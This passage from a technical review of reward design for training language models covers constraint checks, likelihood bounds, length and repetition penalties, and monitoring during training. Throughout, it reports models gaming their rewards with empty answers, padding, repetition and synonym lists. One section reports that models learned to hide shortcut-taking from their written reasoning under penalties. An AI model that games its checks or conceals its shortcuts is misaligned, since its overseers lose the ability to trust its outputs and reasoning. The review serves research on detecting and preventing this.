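Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) also tested the objection in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. They took tasks that a model had solved, extracted five constraints from its correct answer to each (on length, keywords, method, style and structure), and added them to the task. The original answer would satisfy every constraint that was extracted correctly, and a manual check found that 195 of 200 constraints matched the answer they came from.

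When constraints were added, models failed some tasks they had solved without them. Across mathematics, questions that require several facts, and programming, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4% of the tasks it had solved before, while models with 32 to 72 billion parameters solved between 65% and 82%. Some of these failures would have occurred on any second attempt with a longer prompt. When the researchers reworded mathematics problems to the same length without adding constraints, six models still solved 93–98% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 86–91% with constraints. The constraints themselves therefore lowered this rate by 3 to 8 percentage points in mathematics.

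This result weakens the objection, because quality can drop even without a conflict. It also weakens the case for calling every drop reward hacking, since a constraint can distract a model that has not learned to exploit a verifier. Many of the failures were reasoning errors, and the models paid more attention to the constraints when they failed than when they succeeded.

"Reward hacking" fairly describes the controlled training runs, where the reward rose and the answers got worse even without a conflict. For the frontier models, Yoon and colleagues show that the benchmark does not detect empty answers, but the cause of those answers could be training on verifiers, distraction or a deliberate priority for constraints.

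### Rewarding likelihood, within limits

Yoon and colleagues trace the fault to a missing term. Write x for the request, c for the constraint and y for the answer. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The last factor, p(c | x), is the same for every answer. An answer is therefore probable, given the request and the constraint, if it satisfies the constraint and is a likely answer to the request alone. Rule checks approximate the first condition but do not test whether the text is a likely answer to the request.

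A language model can supply the second, because it assigns a probability to any text. The researchers used the frozen reference model, which is already used in training for the KL penalty. They gave it the request without the constraint and computed ℓ, the average log-probability per token of the answer. "Config" is a very unlikely reply to a request for an explanation, so its ℓ is low.

One experiment rewarded likelihood directly by adding a bonus of 0.1 × exp(ℓ), where ℓ is the average log-probability per token, to the reward of any answer that met at least one constraint. The model began to repeat itself. Once a phrase has occurred a few times, a language model predicts the next repetition almost with certainty, so each repeated token has a log-probability near zero and raises the average. For example, if an answer has 100 tokens with an average of −1.5, adding 300 repeated tokens at −0.1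 each raises the average to −0.45 without telling the reader anything new.

In the experiment, ℓ rose from −1.50 to −0.68, which was worth only about 0.03 points of bonus. But when all the answers to a prompt satisfy the constraints equally, their scores differ only in this bonus, and GRPO enlarges those differences.

Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), sets limits instead. Before training, the reference model writes one answer to the request with its constraints and one answer to the request alone. The program computes ℓ for both, always given the request alone. The first value, ℓ₀, is the lower limit, and the second, ℓ₁, is the upper limit. With r as the fraction of constraints met, an answer in training scores

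- r, if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- r + 0.1, if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and r is above 0
- 0, if ℓ is above ℓ₁

Below the lower limit, the answer fits the request less well than what the model would have written before training, so it gets credit for compliance but no bonus. Above the upper limit, it is more predictable than a natural reply, which suggests repetition. (If ℓ₀ happens to be the larger, there is no bonus, and the score is r up to ℓ₁ and 0 beyond it.)

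The upper limit on likelihood is a hard rule, so an answer that meets every constraint scores 1.1 just below the limit and 0 just above it. The limit also depends partly on chance, because it comes from a single sampled reply, and any other unconstrained reply from the same model would exceed it about half the time. Constrained answers usually have lower likelihoods, so they are wrongly rejected less often, but a good answer in plain, predictable wording can still score 0.

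The table shows what each part does for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average ℓ | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Rule checks | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Rule checks and direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
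| CALIF without upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

The direct bonus produced the worst answers, which were more than three times as long as before training. Only 18% of their two-token sequences were distinct, compared with 71% before. The answers shrank to fragments without the lower limit and grew longer again without the upper one, although the bonus in that version doesn't increase with likelihood. Padding is probably a reliable way to stay above the lower limit.

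The researchers also estimated each limit from eight replies, once with a narrower region and once with a wider one. The results barely changed, so the randomness of a single draw seems to average out over many prompts.

Across the five models, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64 and slightly increased response quality, to 4.59. In direct comparisons with the models trained on rule checks, a judge preferred CALIF's answers 78% of the time, with ties counted as half a win. On three other tests of instruction following, whose criteria also cover content, CALIF beat the untrained models on 40 of 45 measures, while training on rule checks beat them on 14.

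CALIF raised constraint satisfaction by less than half as much as rule checks alone did. Where its models went from failing a constraint to passing it, quality fell by only 0.28 points, but those constraints may have been easier to combine with a good answer. A stronger KL penalty was not an effective alternative, because the setting that restored Qwen3-1.7B's quality to 3.98 left constraint satisfaction at 23.00, barely above the untrained model's.

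CALIF also assumes that the reference model answers the request well without the constraint. Likelihood measures how closely a text resembles that model's usual replies, so a false statement the model tends to make gets the bonus as easily as a true one.

### Judging models and intent checks

*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a judging model to extract the purpose of the instruction and decide whether the answer fulfills it. The reward is 1 if the answer passes this intent check, every rule check and every judged criterion, and 0 otherwise. For example, if a user asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, an answer that just puts the word "title" in such brackets satisfies the rule but fails the intent check, so it gets a reward of 0.

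To measure the effect, they wrote trap instructions that invite four known tricks: copying a placeholder, listing dummy items, repeating a character to reach a count, and copying section markers without writing any sections. These traps are not used in the reward. The intent check reduced the model's use of the tricks from 14.5% of traps to 7.6%. With rule scripts as the only reward, the rate peaked at 65.7%, and a KL penalty didn't keep it low.

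A version without the intent check reached 90.0% on IFEval, above the 87.4% of the best complete model. Anyone choosing by IFEval alone would have picked the version that produced more texts that exploited the rules. The trap figures are also limited, because they cover only tricks that someone anticipated. For example, the four patterns would miss a bare list of musical terms unless one had been written for it.

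In *VerIF*, Peng and colleagues compute the training reward by using code to check countable constraints and a judge to check the rest. Each part returns 1 or 0, and the reward is their average. An empty text that passes the code checks but fails the judge therefore gets 0.5, whereas the strict gate would give it 0. The judge also checks only the stated constraints, not the request as a whole.

Even so, Peng and colleagues' Tülu 3 model rose from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 68.4 to 84.5 on IFEval. In the study that used rule checks alone, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The two models ended at about the same level, but the Tülu 3 model started from a version that hadn't been through preference training and had far more room to improve. Peng and colleagues' second model slipped from 16.6 to 15.5 on AlpacaEval 2. They also trained a version without the judge but gave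 no AlpacaEval result for it, so the judge's contribution to general quality is unknown. On CFBench, which includes constraints on content, removing the judge lowered the score from 72 to 59.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) used language models instead of code, with one writing a checklist for each request and another grading the answer against it. Training on these grades substantially improved instruction following and raised accuracy on the MATH500 problems by 2.0–2.6 points, although the training data contained no mathematics. Constraint checks lowered mathematics accuracy in experiments by Wei and colleagues, but the two studies used different models, so the contrast is only suggestive.

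Training can also address quality and rules in separate stages. In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) first train a model to prefer an answer that meets the constraints on style and content over three that ignore or reverse them. They then apply GRPO with rule checks as the only reward, which is the kind of score that produced empty answers elsewhere.

Their models seem to have avoided that. The Tülu 3 version rose from 22.1 to 50.3 on IFBench and from 6.3 to 7.1 on MT-Bench, where a judge rates conversations out of 10. A Qwen model gained nearly 20 points on IFBench and stayed level on MT-Bench. Since MT-Bench doesn't add checkable constraints to its requests, it could miss the loss that AlpacaEval 2 apparently missed in OLMo 3. Hong and colleagues also tried the second stage without the first but didn't report an MT-Bench score for it, and all their results come from single runs.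 The first stage did improve compliance, but whether it also protects the quality of the answers remains an open question.

The CALIF study offers the fairest comparison of a judge with another remedy, since it kept the training data and the size of the bonus the same. It replaced the likelihood condition with a judging model, and an answer earned the 0.1 bonus if the judge rated it above that judge's average. The study tested two judges, the untrained model itself and a larger model with 30 billion parameters. Each cell in the table gives constraint satisfaction and response quality.

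| Model | CALIF | Untrained model as judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 29.78 / 5.23 | 28.11 / 4.64 | 26.89 / 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 43.33 / 4.95 | 39.33 / 5.23 | 41.00 / 5.32 |

The larger judge gave the best response quality for both models, and CALIF gave the best compliance. The quality figures are somewhat biased toward the judges, which rated answers in training with the same instructions that the final evaluation used. The differences are small compared with the average of 1.55 points of quality that the five models lost under rule checks alone. CALIF has the advantage of needing no second model and no written ratings. A judge is the safer choice when the starting model answers requests badly, because CALIF's limits come from that model's replies.

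## Short, repetitive, padded or reworded text that penalties reward

Soft penalties and bonuses lead to a wider range of degenerate outputs than rule checks, which let empty answers through. The kind of output depends on which part of the score a model can raise easily.

| Degenerate output | What earns the points | Repair that researchers tried |
|---|---|---|
| Very short text | A length deduction that a model can avoid without doing the task | Applying the deduction only to correct answers |
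| Repetition | A reward for length | A penalty on repeated phrases |
| Lists of near-synonyms | A measure that ignores surplus words | A factor that falls as the list grows |
| Unnatural wording | A vocabulary score that outweighs fluency, as in early versions of Re-RIGHT | A steeper penalty for awkwardness |
| Shortcuts that the model no longer mentions | A penalty on mentioning them | Leaving the model's reasoning out of the score |

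### Very short text

A length deduction can make giving up the best choice. Suppose a model solves a question with probability p if it reasons for L tokens, a correct answer earns 1 point, and each token deducts c points. An attempt then scores p − cL on average, while stopping at once scores about 0. Giving up scores higher whenever p is less than cL, so the model gives up on the hardest questions first. If the deduction is 0.1 points per 1,000 tokens, a question that needs 3,000 tokens is worth attempting only if the model has more than a 30% chance of solving it.

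If only correct answers lose points for length, an attempt earns p × (1 − cL). With the same deduction, this is above zero for any attempt shorter than 10,000 tokens, however small p is, so giving up no longer scores higher than trying. The calculation fits the drop in task reward in the GR3 experiments that added a length term.

A model can also skip work that doesn't affect its score. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained models on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Each response had to contain a reasoning section, then the letter of the chosen answer. For a question about a patient with itchy, watery eyes, one model's reasoning was a single sentence naming ketotifen eye drops as the best treatment. A program that checks only the letter and the layout gives that response the same score as one with a careful diagnosis.

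### Repetition

Some developers reward length because hard questions often need more reasoning. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models exploited such rewards. One of its designs rewarded solutions for the number of complex reasoning actions they contained, up to a preset maximum. The maximum limits the reward a model can gain this way, but below it, an empty check adds as much reward as a useful one.

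The fullest account comes from Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems, at first with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no length term. Responses grew until many exceeded the maximum of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers then added a length term to stabilize the training. Under the new score, correct answers lose points as they get longer, while wrong answers lose fewer points, so that the model keeps working on questions it can't yet solve. The score follows half a cosine wave:

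r_L + ½ × (r₀ − r_L) × (1 + cos(πL / L_max))

r₀ is the score at length zero and r_L is the score at the maximum length. Both have separate values for correct and wrong answers. An answer that reaches the maximum length gets a fixed penalty instead.

Suppose the reward for a correct answer falls from 1 to 0.5 as its length grows to 16,000 tokens, while the reward for a wrong answer rises from −1 to −0.5. Padding a wrong answer from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens then gains about 0.35 points, and padding a correct one loses the same amount. If padding doesn't affect whether the answer is right, it raises the average reward on every question that the model gets right less than half the time.

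The new score stabilized length and accuracy. But after enough training, the model began lengthening its answers to hard questions by repeating itself. It also wrote "alternatively," less often, which suggests it was trying fewer approaches. Consistent with the calculation, Yeo and colleagues saw the strongest pressure towards longer answers, and the most repetition, when accuracy in training was low. When they made the score for correct answers rise with length as well, length grew explosively.

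To fix this, they penalized repeated n-grams (sequences of n tokens). They trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which can give each token its own reward, whereas GRPO usually gives every token in a response the same advantage. The penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens themselves rather than to the whole response.

A setting called the discount factor controls how far back a reward or penalty reaches. With a factor of 0.99, a token 500 places before a penalty receives less than 1% of it. A low factor works well for penalizing repetition, because the penalty falls mainly on the repeated tokens. The steps that lead to a correct answer may come thousands of tokens before it, so rewarding correctness requires a high factor. When the researchers lowered the factor for correctness, the model quickly dropped any approach that didn't lead to an answer at once, and its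 performance fell.

With the repetition penalty, the model did better on the benchmarks and wrote shorter answers. The two runs otherwise used the same score, so the comparison isolates the penalty well, but each setup was run only once. An n-gram penalty also catches only exact repetition, so a model could still pad its answers by rewording what it has already said. A length reward is not the only cause of repetition, since a bonus for likely text had the same effect in the CALIF study.

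### Lists of near-synonyms

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to watch a video clip and list the emotions of the person in it. The model may use any words, so the scoring program has to accept "happy" as a match for "joyful". It works in four steps:

1. Reduce each word to its base form.
2. Replace synonyms with a single word.
3. Look up each word on an emotion wheel, a chart that sorts shades of emotion into a few basic groups.
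4. Remove duplicates and compare the remaining groups with those in the reference list.

The result is an F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's groups that are right and R is the share of the reference groups that the model found. The program averages this score over five wheels.

The scoring does not penalize extra synonyms, because it merges them into one group before the comparison. During training, the model began to write long lists full of redundant words. Lian and colleagues explain that each additional word is another chance to match the reference list.

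The F1 score encourages guessing even when a guess is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose the reference list has two groups and the model has named one of them, for an F1 score of 0.67. Adding another group raises the score to 1 if the guess is right and lowers it to 0.5 if it is wrong. Guessing therefore raises the expected score if the chance of being right is more than one in three.

The researchers multiplied the score by a factor that is 1 until the model's list is longer than the reference list. They tried three shapes, where n is the number of words in the model's list and m the number in the reference list:

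- P₁ = 1 / (n − m + 1)
- P₂ = m / n
- P₃ = log m / log n

| Reference words | Words in the model's list | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Lian and colleagues describe P₃ as the mildest penalty, which is true when the reference list has at least three words. If the reference list has only one word, P₃ acts as a hard rule and gives any longer list a score of 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

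The next table gives results on a test of 532 clips. The model without reinforcement learning scored 62.52.

| Penalty | Score, single run | Score, mean of three runs | Overlong lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.39 | not given | yes |
| P₁ | 67.60 | 67.74 | no |
| P₂ | 67.79 | 68.05 | no |
| P₃ | 68.05 | 68.00 | no |

Every penalty shape stopped the overlong lists and lowered the score by less than a point. The researchers advise against P₁ because it also caused what they call reward degradation. The three-run averages for P₂ and P₃ differ by only 0.05, which is no reason to prefer P₃. The paper records only whether the lists were too long, so how much shorter they became is unknown. The test score can't be used to work this out either, because it uses the same measure that ignores extra synonyms.

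Training with P₃ didn't entirely stop the model from listing too much. On four sentiment tests, where "positive" or "negative" would have been enough, it scored 0.2 to 1.9 points lower than the model without reinforcement learning. Lian and colleagues attribute this partly to the P₃ model's tendency to add finer emotion words.

### Shortcuts that the model no longer mentions

A penalty on words makes sense when the words themselves are the fault, such as words outside the vocabulary list in a notice for language learners. It can backfire when the words are only a sign of some other fault, because a model can avoid the words without fixing that fault.

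Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe such a case at Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered a model's written reasoning as well. Over a small training run that was not part of any production model, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts.

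If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions track how many the model took, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Judged by the model's vocabulary, the run would have seemed a large improvement, even though the behavior got worse.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although there is little of it and the run was small.

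Google cites the case as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. That precaution may not be enough, because penalizing the final output can also change the reasoning. A research note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, describes a model that could read the correct answer from a variable named GROUND_TRUTH. The researchers penalized the phrase "ground truth" only in the final output. The phrase almost vanished from the reasoning too, but the model kept reading the answer from the variable. In another version, the penalty came from a judging model instead of a count of the phrase, and the trained model again mentioned its shortcut less in both places. The effect therefore doesn't depend on banning a particular phrase.

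### Closing one shortcut and opening another

A rule that stops one kind of degenerate output can lead a model to produce another. Yeo and colleagues added a length term to keep answers from growing too long, then needed a repetition penalty because the length term led the model to repeat itself.

Automated essay scoring has had the same problem for longer. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited writers to fool e-rater, the scoring program of the testing company ETS. One writer repeated a few paragraphs 37 times and got the top mark. ETS later had e-rater flag essays for faults such as heavy repetition. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built the BABEL generator, which takes up to three keywords and produces a grammatical but senseless essay full of rare words. Several scoring programs gave its essays high marks.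 *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes a screening rule that recognizes them. Perelman replied in 2020 that no student could use the generator in an exam, and that e-rater still seemed to reward nonsense in elaborate vocabulary.

Adding components to a score can also make it less useful without creating an identifiable shortcut. An earlier version of the emotion study, *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested combinations of five rewards on a model that wrote out its reasoning. Training on accuracy alone gave 63.35, and adding a format check raised this to 66.49. Adding three more rewards, for consistent reasoning, correct emotion words in the reasoning and agreement with the video, lowered the result to 59.53, below the 62.52 of the model without reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the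 drop to interference between the rewards.

But a new rule doesn't always cause new trouble. The repetition penalty improved both accuracy and length, and the penalties on emotion lists removed the overlong lists at little cost. Tarek and Beheshti's medical study offers a further test, because they added two penalties and measured how often the models still broke the rules. Their score is

R − 0.5 × P_answer − 0.3 × P_structure

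R is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 if both the answer and the format are wrong. The printed formula doesn't define R for a correct answer in the wrong format. P_answer applies when the reasoning closely resembles a stock phrase such as "the correct answer is", and it equals the degree of resemblance. P_structure is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning section.

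Two models with 3 billion parameters were trained on 1,000 exam questions. The table shows how often they broke one of the two rules on 200 questions of the same type and 200 from a different test.

| Model and test | Untrained | Trained without penalties | Trained with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, same type | 60% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5, different test | 57% | 45% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2, same type | 3% | 11% | 6% |
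| Llama 3.2, different test | 30% | 32% | 36% |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen on both tests. With them, Llama had fewer violations on familiar questions but more on the different test, where its accuracy also dropped from 20% to 15%. The increase in violations was only eight answers, so it could easily be chance.

Most of the improvement seems to be in layout. In a separate check with several thresholds, the share of responses with too much text before the reasoning section fell from 13% to 2%. Even without the penalties, at most 1% of responses gave away the answer without reasoning, so there was little to reduce.

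The main weakness is that the researchers counted violations with the same two detectors they had used for the penalties, so a model that learned to evade a detector would appear to have stopped committing violations. Since P_answer compares the whole reasoning section with each stock phrase, adding a few irrelevant sentences about the patient would probably lower the resemblance and avoid the penalty. The study's other checks can't rule this out. Two judging models rated Llama's responses for reward hacking, but their ratings did not correlate. Fifteen people preferred the responses of the Llama model trained with penalties to those of the untrained model, but they did not compare them with responses from the model trained without penalties.

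## Testing a scoring function and correcting it during training

Before training starts, a designer can find many of the faults described so far by writing a few deliberately bad texts and checking whether any of them outscores an acceptable one. Other faults appear only after the model has been trained to raise its score over thousands of attempts. To find and fix these, the designer has to monitor training and change the scoring function while the model learns.

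### Tests with deliberately bad texts

The six drafts of the notice make a small test set. Drafts A and C are acceptable. Draft B is one word over the limit, D has only five words, E is twice the permitted length and F makes no sense. The table applies three checks to scoring functions from earlier sections. The last check treats the six drafts as one GRPO group.

| Scoring function | Bad draft above A or C | Overlong draft above one within the limit | Bad draft with a positive advantage |
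|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit and word list only | D and F, above A | none | D and F |
| Subtraction, no rule | B | B | B |
| Rule, then subtraction, rejection score 0 | none | B and E, above F | none |
| Rule, then subtraction, rejection score −3.3 | none | none | D and F |
| Rule, then multiplication, rejection score 0 | none | none | none |

A designer needs all three checks. The first alone would pass a rejection score of 0, and the first two together would pass −3.3.

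The test set should also include an empty text. It has no words over the limit and no words outside the allowed list, so a score made only of those two rules gives it full marks. Multiplication gives it 0, the same score as the rejected drafts, which is another reason to set the rejection score slightly below zero.

The result holds only for the weights tested. When penalties are subtracted, for example, Draft D scores higher than Draft A once the penalties are just over three times their original size. A designer who expects to tune the weights should therefore run the checks over the whole range they might use.

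The table also assumes that the quality score for Draft F is only 0.05 because the draft is nonsense. Scoring programs have given high marks to BABEL's senseless essays. If a reward model gave Draft F 0.80, F would beat Draft A under subtraction (0.60 to 0.57) and multiplication (0.64 to 0.616). The test therefore has to use the real quality model on real texts.

Padding a draft is a good way to test that model. Adding 15 filler words to Draft C brings it to 60 words and increases the penalty subtracted from its score by another 0.15, so the score rises only if the model raises its quality rating by more than that. Testing one-word edits reveals sharp drops in the score, such as the one at Draft B's 61st word.

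Designers can also test rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judging model checks one at a time. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts, and mentions benchmarks that test rubrics with adversarial answers to impossible tasks. No answer to an impossible task can be good, so a high score suggests that a criterion is faulty.

A tester can include only the tricks that someone has thought of. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for a sports broadcast script. The criterion required only that the output be a script, and the model in training returned Python code.

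### What to monitor

Developers should record each component of the score separately, because the total can rise while something important gets worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that this happened even when a strong judge applied the rubric correctly. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the judge with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%.

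On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. This happened because criteria about what an answer should contain carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight. The model's success on those criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on criteria about what to leave out declined. Separate totals for the two kinds of criteria would have shown the problem.

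Recording how often each hard rule rejects texts is also useful. A rule that rejects nearly everything leaves many groups without a training signal. If a rule stops rejecting texts, the model may have learned to follow the rule or to get past the checker, and someone has to read samples to find out which.

The most important thing to track is a measure of quality that isn't used in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model for this. It stood in for human readers and supplied the labels for the reward model used in training. Past a certain point, raising the training reward lowered the gold score.

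Fu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they checked a model ten times during one pass through the training data. They used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the model's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning. The training reward kept rising, but the model's win rate fell once the reward passed about 6. Capping the reward and raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 each reduced the damage.

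Their preferred fix subtracts a reference answer's score from the answer's score and passes the difference through an S-shaped function, as GR3 does for chat, so the reward can't exceed 1 however high the raw score is. On AlpacaEval 2, this method's win rate was at least 5 percentage points higher than its competitors'.

An outside judge can share the training judge's biases. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* therefore used one verifier for training and three strong judges from different model families for evaluation. Developers also weaken an outside measure whenever they use it to choose among runs, because this is a mild form of best-of-N selection. They need another measure reserved for the final evaluation.

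### Penalty weights that adjust themselves

Monitoring can show that texts are too long without showing how much to raise the length penalty. The Lagrangian method is a standard technique for maximizing one quantity while keeping another within a limit. It automatically raises the penalty's weight while the model exceeds the limit and lowers the weight while the model stays within the limit.

In *Reward Constrained Interactive Recommendation with Natural Language Feedback*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) extended the method from product recommendations to generated sentences. A second network detected negative sentiment, and the weight on its output rose when violations exceeded a set level.

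In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) applied constraints to training on human feedback. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for resembling a reference reply in wording and another for matching its intent. As each reward rose, held-out measures of quality and diversity improved, then got worse. They call these turning points proxy points, and their method adjusts the weights during training so that each reward reaches its proxy point without passing it. The proxy points shift when the rewards are combined, so finding them takes several training runs or repeated checks against the held-out measures during one run.

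A recent version controls length. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, score an answer of length L as

R − λ × max(L / B − 1, 0)

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, B is a token budget and λ is the weight. After each batch of answers, with an average length of L̄, the program updates the weight:

new λ = λ + η × (L̄ / B − 1), kept between 0 and a ceiling Λ

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. The table starts from λ = 0 with a budget of 2,000 tokens. The step size of 0.1 and the average lengths are invented.

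| Batch | Average length | Change in λ | New λ | Deduction for a 3,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | +0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 2,800 | +0.04 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 1,600 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.035 |

If the answers stay within budget for long enough, λ returns to zero and the model trains on correctness alone. Developers who tighten a length cap in stages make similar adjustments by hand.

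Two limits guard against earlier faults. The deduction is never negative, so an answer gains nothing by being shorter than the budget. In an earlier version it could go negative, and the model drifted towards extremely short answers. The other limit is a ceiling on λ, Λ = B / (L_max − B), where B is the budget and L_max is the maximum length. While λ is below Λ, even the longest correct answer scores above 0 and so beats a short wrong one. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, Λ is 1.

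Liu and colleagues trained DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with this budget and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 51.06% to 50.28%, and the model used 52% fewer tokens. On AIME 2024, the hardest benchmark, accuracy fell from 38.75% to 34.79%.

Plain GRPO also shortened the answers, by 33%, probably because training cut them off at about 4,000 tokens. Its accuracy was lower, at 48.40%, so the adjustable penalty produced shorter and more accurate answers than the cutoff alone. In tests that allowed much longer answers, the model averaged 2,462 tokens, so it didn't fully keep to the 2,000-token budget on new problems.

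The method limits only the average length, which suits a computing budget but not the notice, since notices averaging exactly 60 words would often be too long for the space. GRPO also makes λ less meaningful, because λ cancels out in groups where every answer is wrong, as the weight of any added length term does.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) updates a separate weight for each constraint, so a designer could raise the penalty for unlisted words while lowering the penalty for length.

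### New penalties during training

An adjustable weight helps only with faults that the designer has already defined. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, let a language model define new ones. Their method, Dynalize, scores a text as

reward model's score − 0.5 × number of active penalties that apply

A reply that the reward model scores at 1.4 but that triggers three penalties totaling 1.5 ends up with −0.1. A plainer reply that scores 0.8 and triggers no penalties keeps its 0.8. The variant of GRPO used in training subtracts the group's mean score without dividing by the standard deviation, so each penalty keeps its intended size.

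The list of penalties starts empty and changes as follows:

1. Every five training steps, a large model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent texts, two from each of 16 groups. It sees their scores, whether training is reinforcing or discouraging them, and the current penalties.
2. It looks for bad habits in the texts that training is reinforcing and describes each habit so that a judge can recognize it in a single text. A proposal needs evidence from at least two groups.
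3. A further check discards proposals that overlap with an existing penalty. At most one new penalty enters the list each time.
4. A smaller judging model checks every training text against the whole list.
5. When no sampled text triggers a penalty any longer, the program removes it.

The proposals run in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for them.

Baldo and colleagues, most of them at the company Sword Health, trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. For clinical counseling, the reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences, and the outside measure was MindEval, which rates simulated conversations from 1 to 6. For creative writing, the outside measure was a benchmark that rates stories from 0 to 100. "Late" is the average over steps 150 to 200.

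| Training | Counseling, best | Counseling, late | Writing, best | Writing, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the outside measures fell. Dynalize ended with lower reward-model scores but better results on both benchmarks. It also beat the best checkpoint of the ordinary run, so stopping that run early would not have matched Dynalize's results.

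GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have favored Dynalize. For counseling, the researchers had two other models rate the same conversations. Dynalize's late lead was 0.45 points with GLM 5.2 as judge, and 0.46 and 0.64 points with the other two. The researchers report no such check for the stories.

In the run without penalties, the share of counseling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost all the stories contained "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits like these also spread to the reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. The share of reasoning texts that named the online forum behind the story prompts rose from 1% to 59%.

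An opening "Okay" is harmless in a single reply, so a judge that reads replies one at a time is unlikely to penalize it. The problem is visible only across many replies, so the proposing model reads a sample from different groups. The opening also became more common under Dynalize until a penalty explicitly covered it.

During the counseling run, Dynalize introduced 20 penalties, including ones for asking several questions at once and for explaining a technique at length. At the end, replies from the run without penalties triggered more than four of these on average, while Dynalize's replies triggered fewer than two. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, but the most common ones persisted at low rates, so their penalties stayed on the list. The model probably also replaced some penalized habits with new ones. For instance, one of the Dynalize replies printed in the paper opens with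 "Got it."

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 new comparisons that ranked a high-scoring reply without the known habits above one with them, and added these to the original 30,000 or so. Accuracy on the reward model's test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. In a new training run, MindEval scores again rose and then fell, and the replies showed mostly different habits, such as closing a conversation with a fragment like "Night."

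The method needs a large second model and a judge that reads every text. It can penalize a habit only after it appears, so the model always learns a little of each one first. The researchers did not try training a model with the finished list from the first step, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from updating the list during training.

### Vetoes

A high enough score from the reward model can offset a deduction of 0.5 for a bad habit. That is reasonable for "Okay" but not for a trick that makes the whole score meaningless. A veto is a hard rule against such a trick, and it cancels any credit the text received elsewhere.

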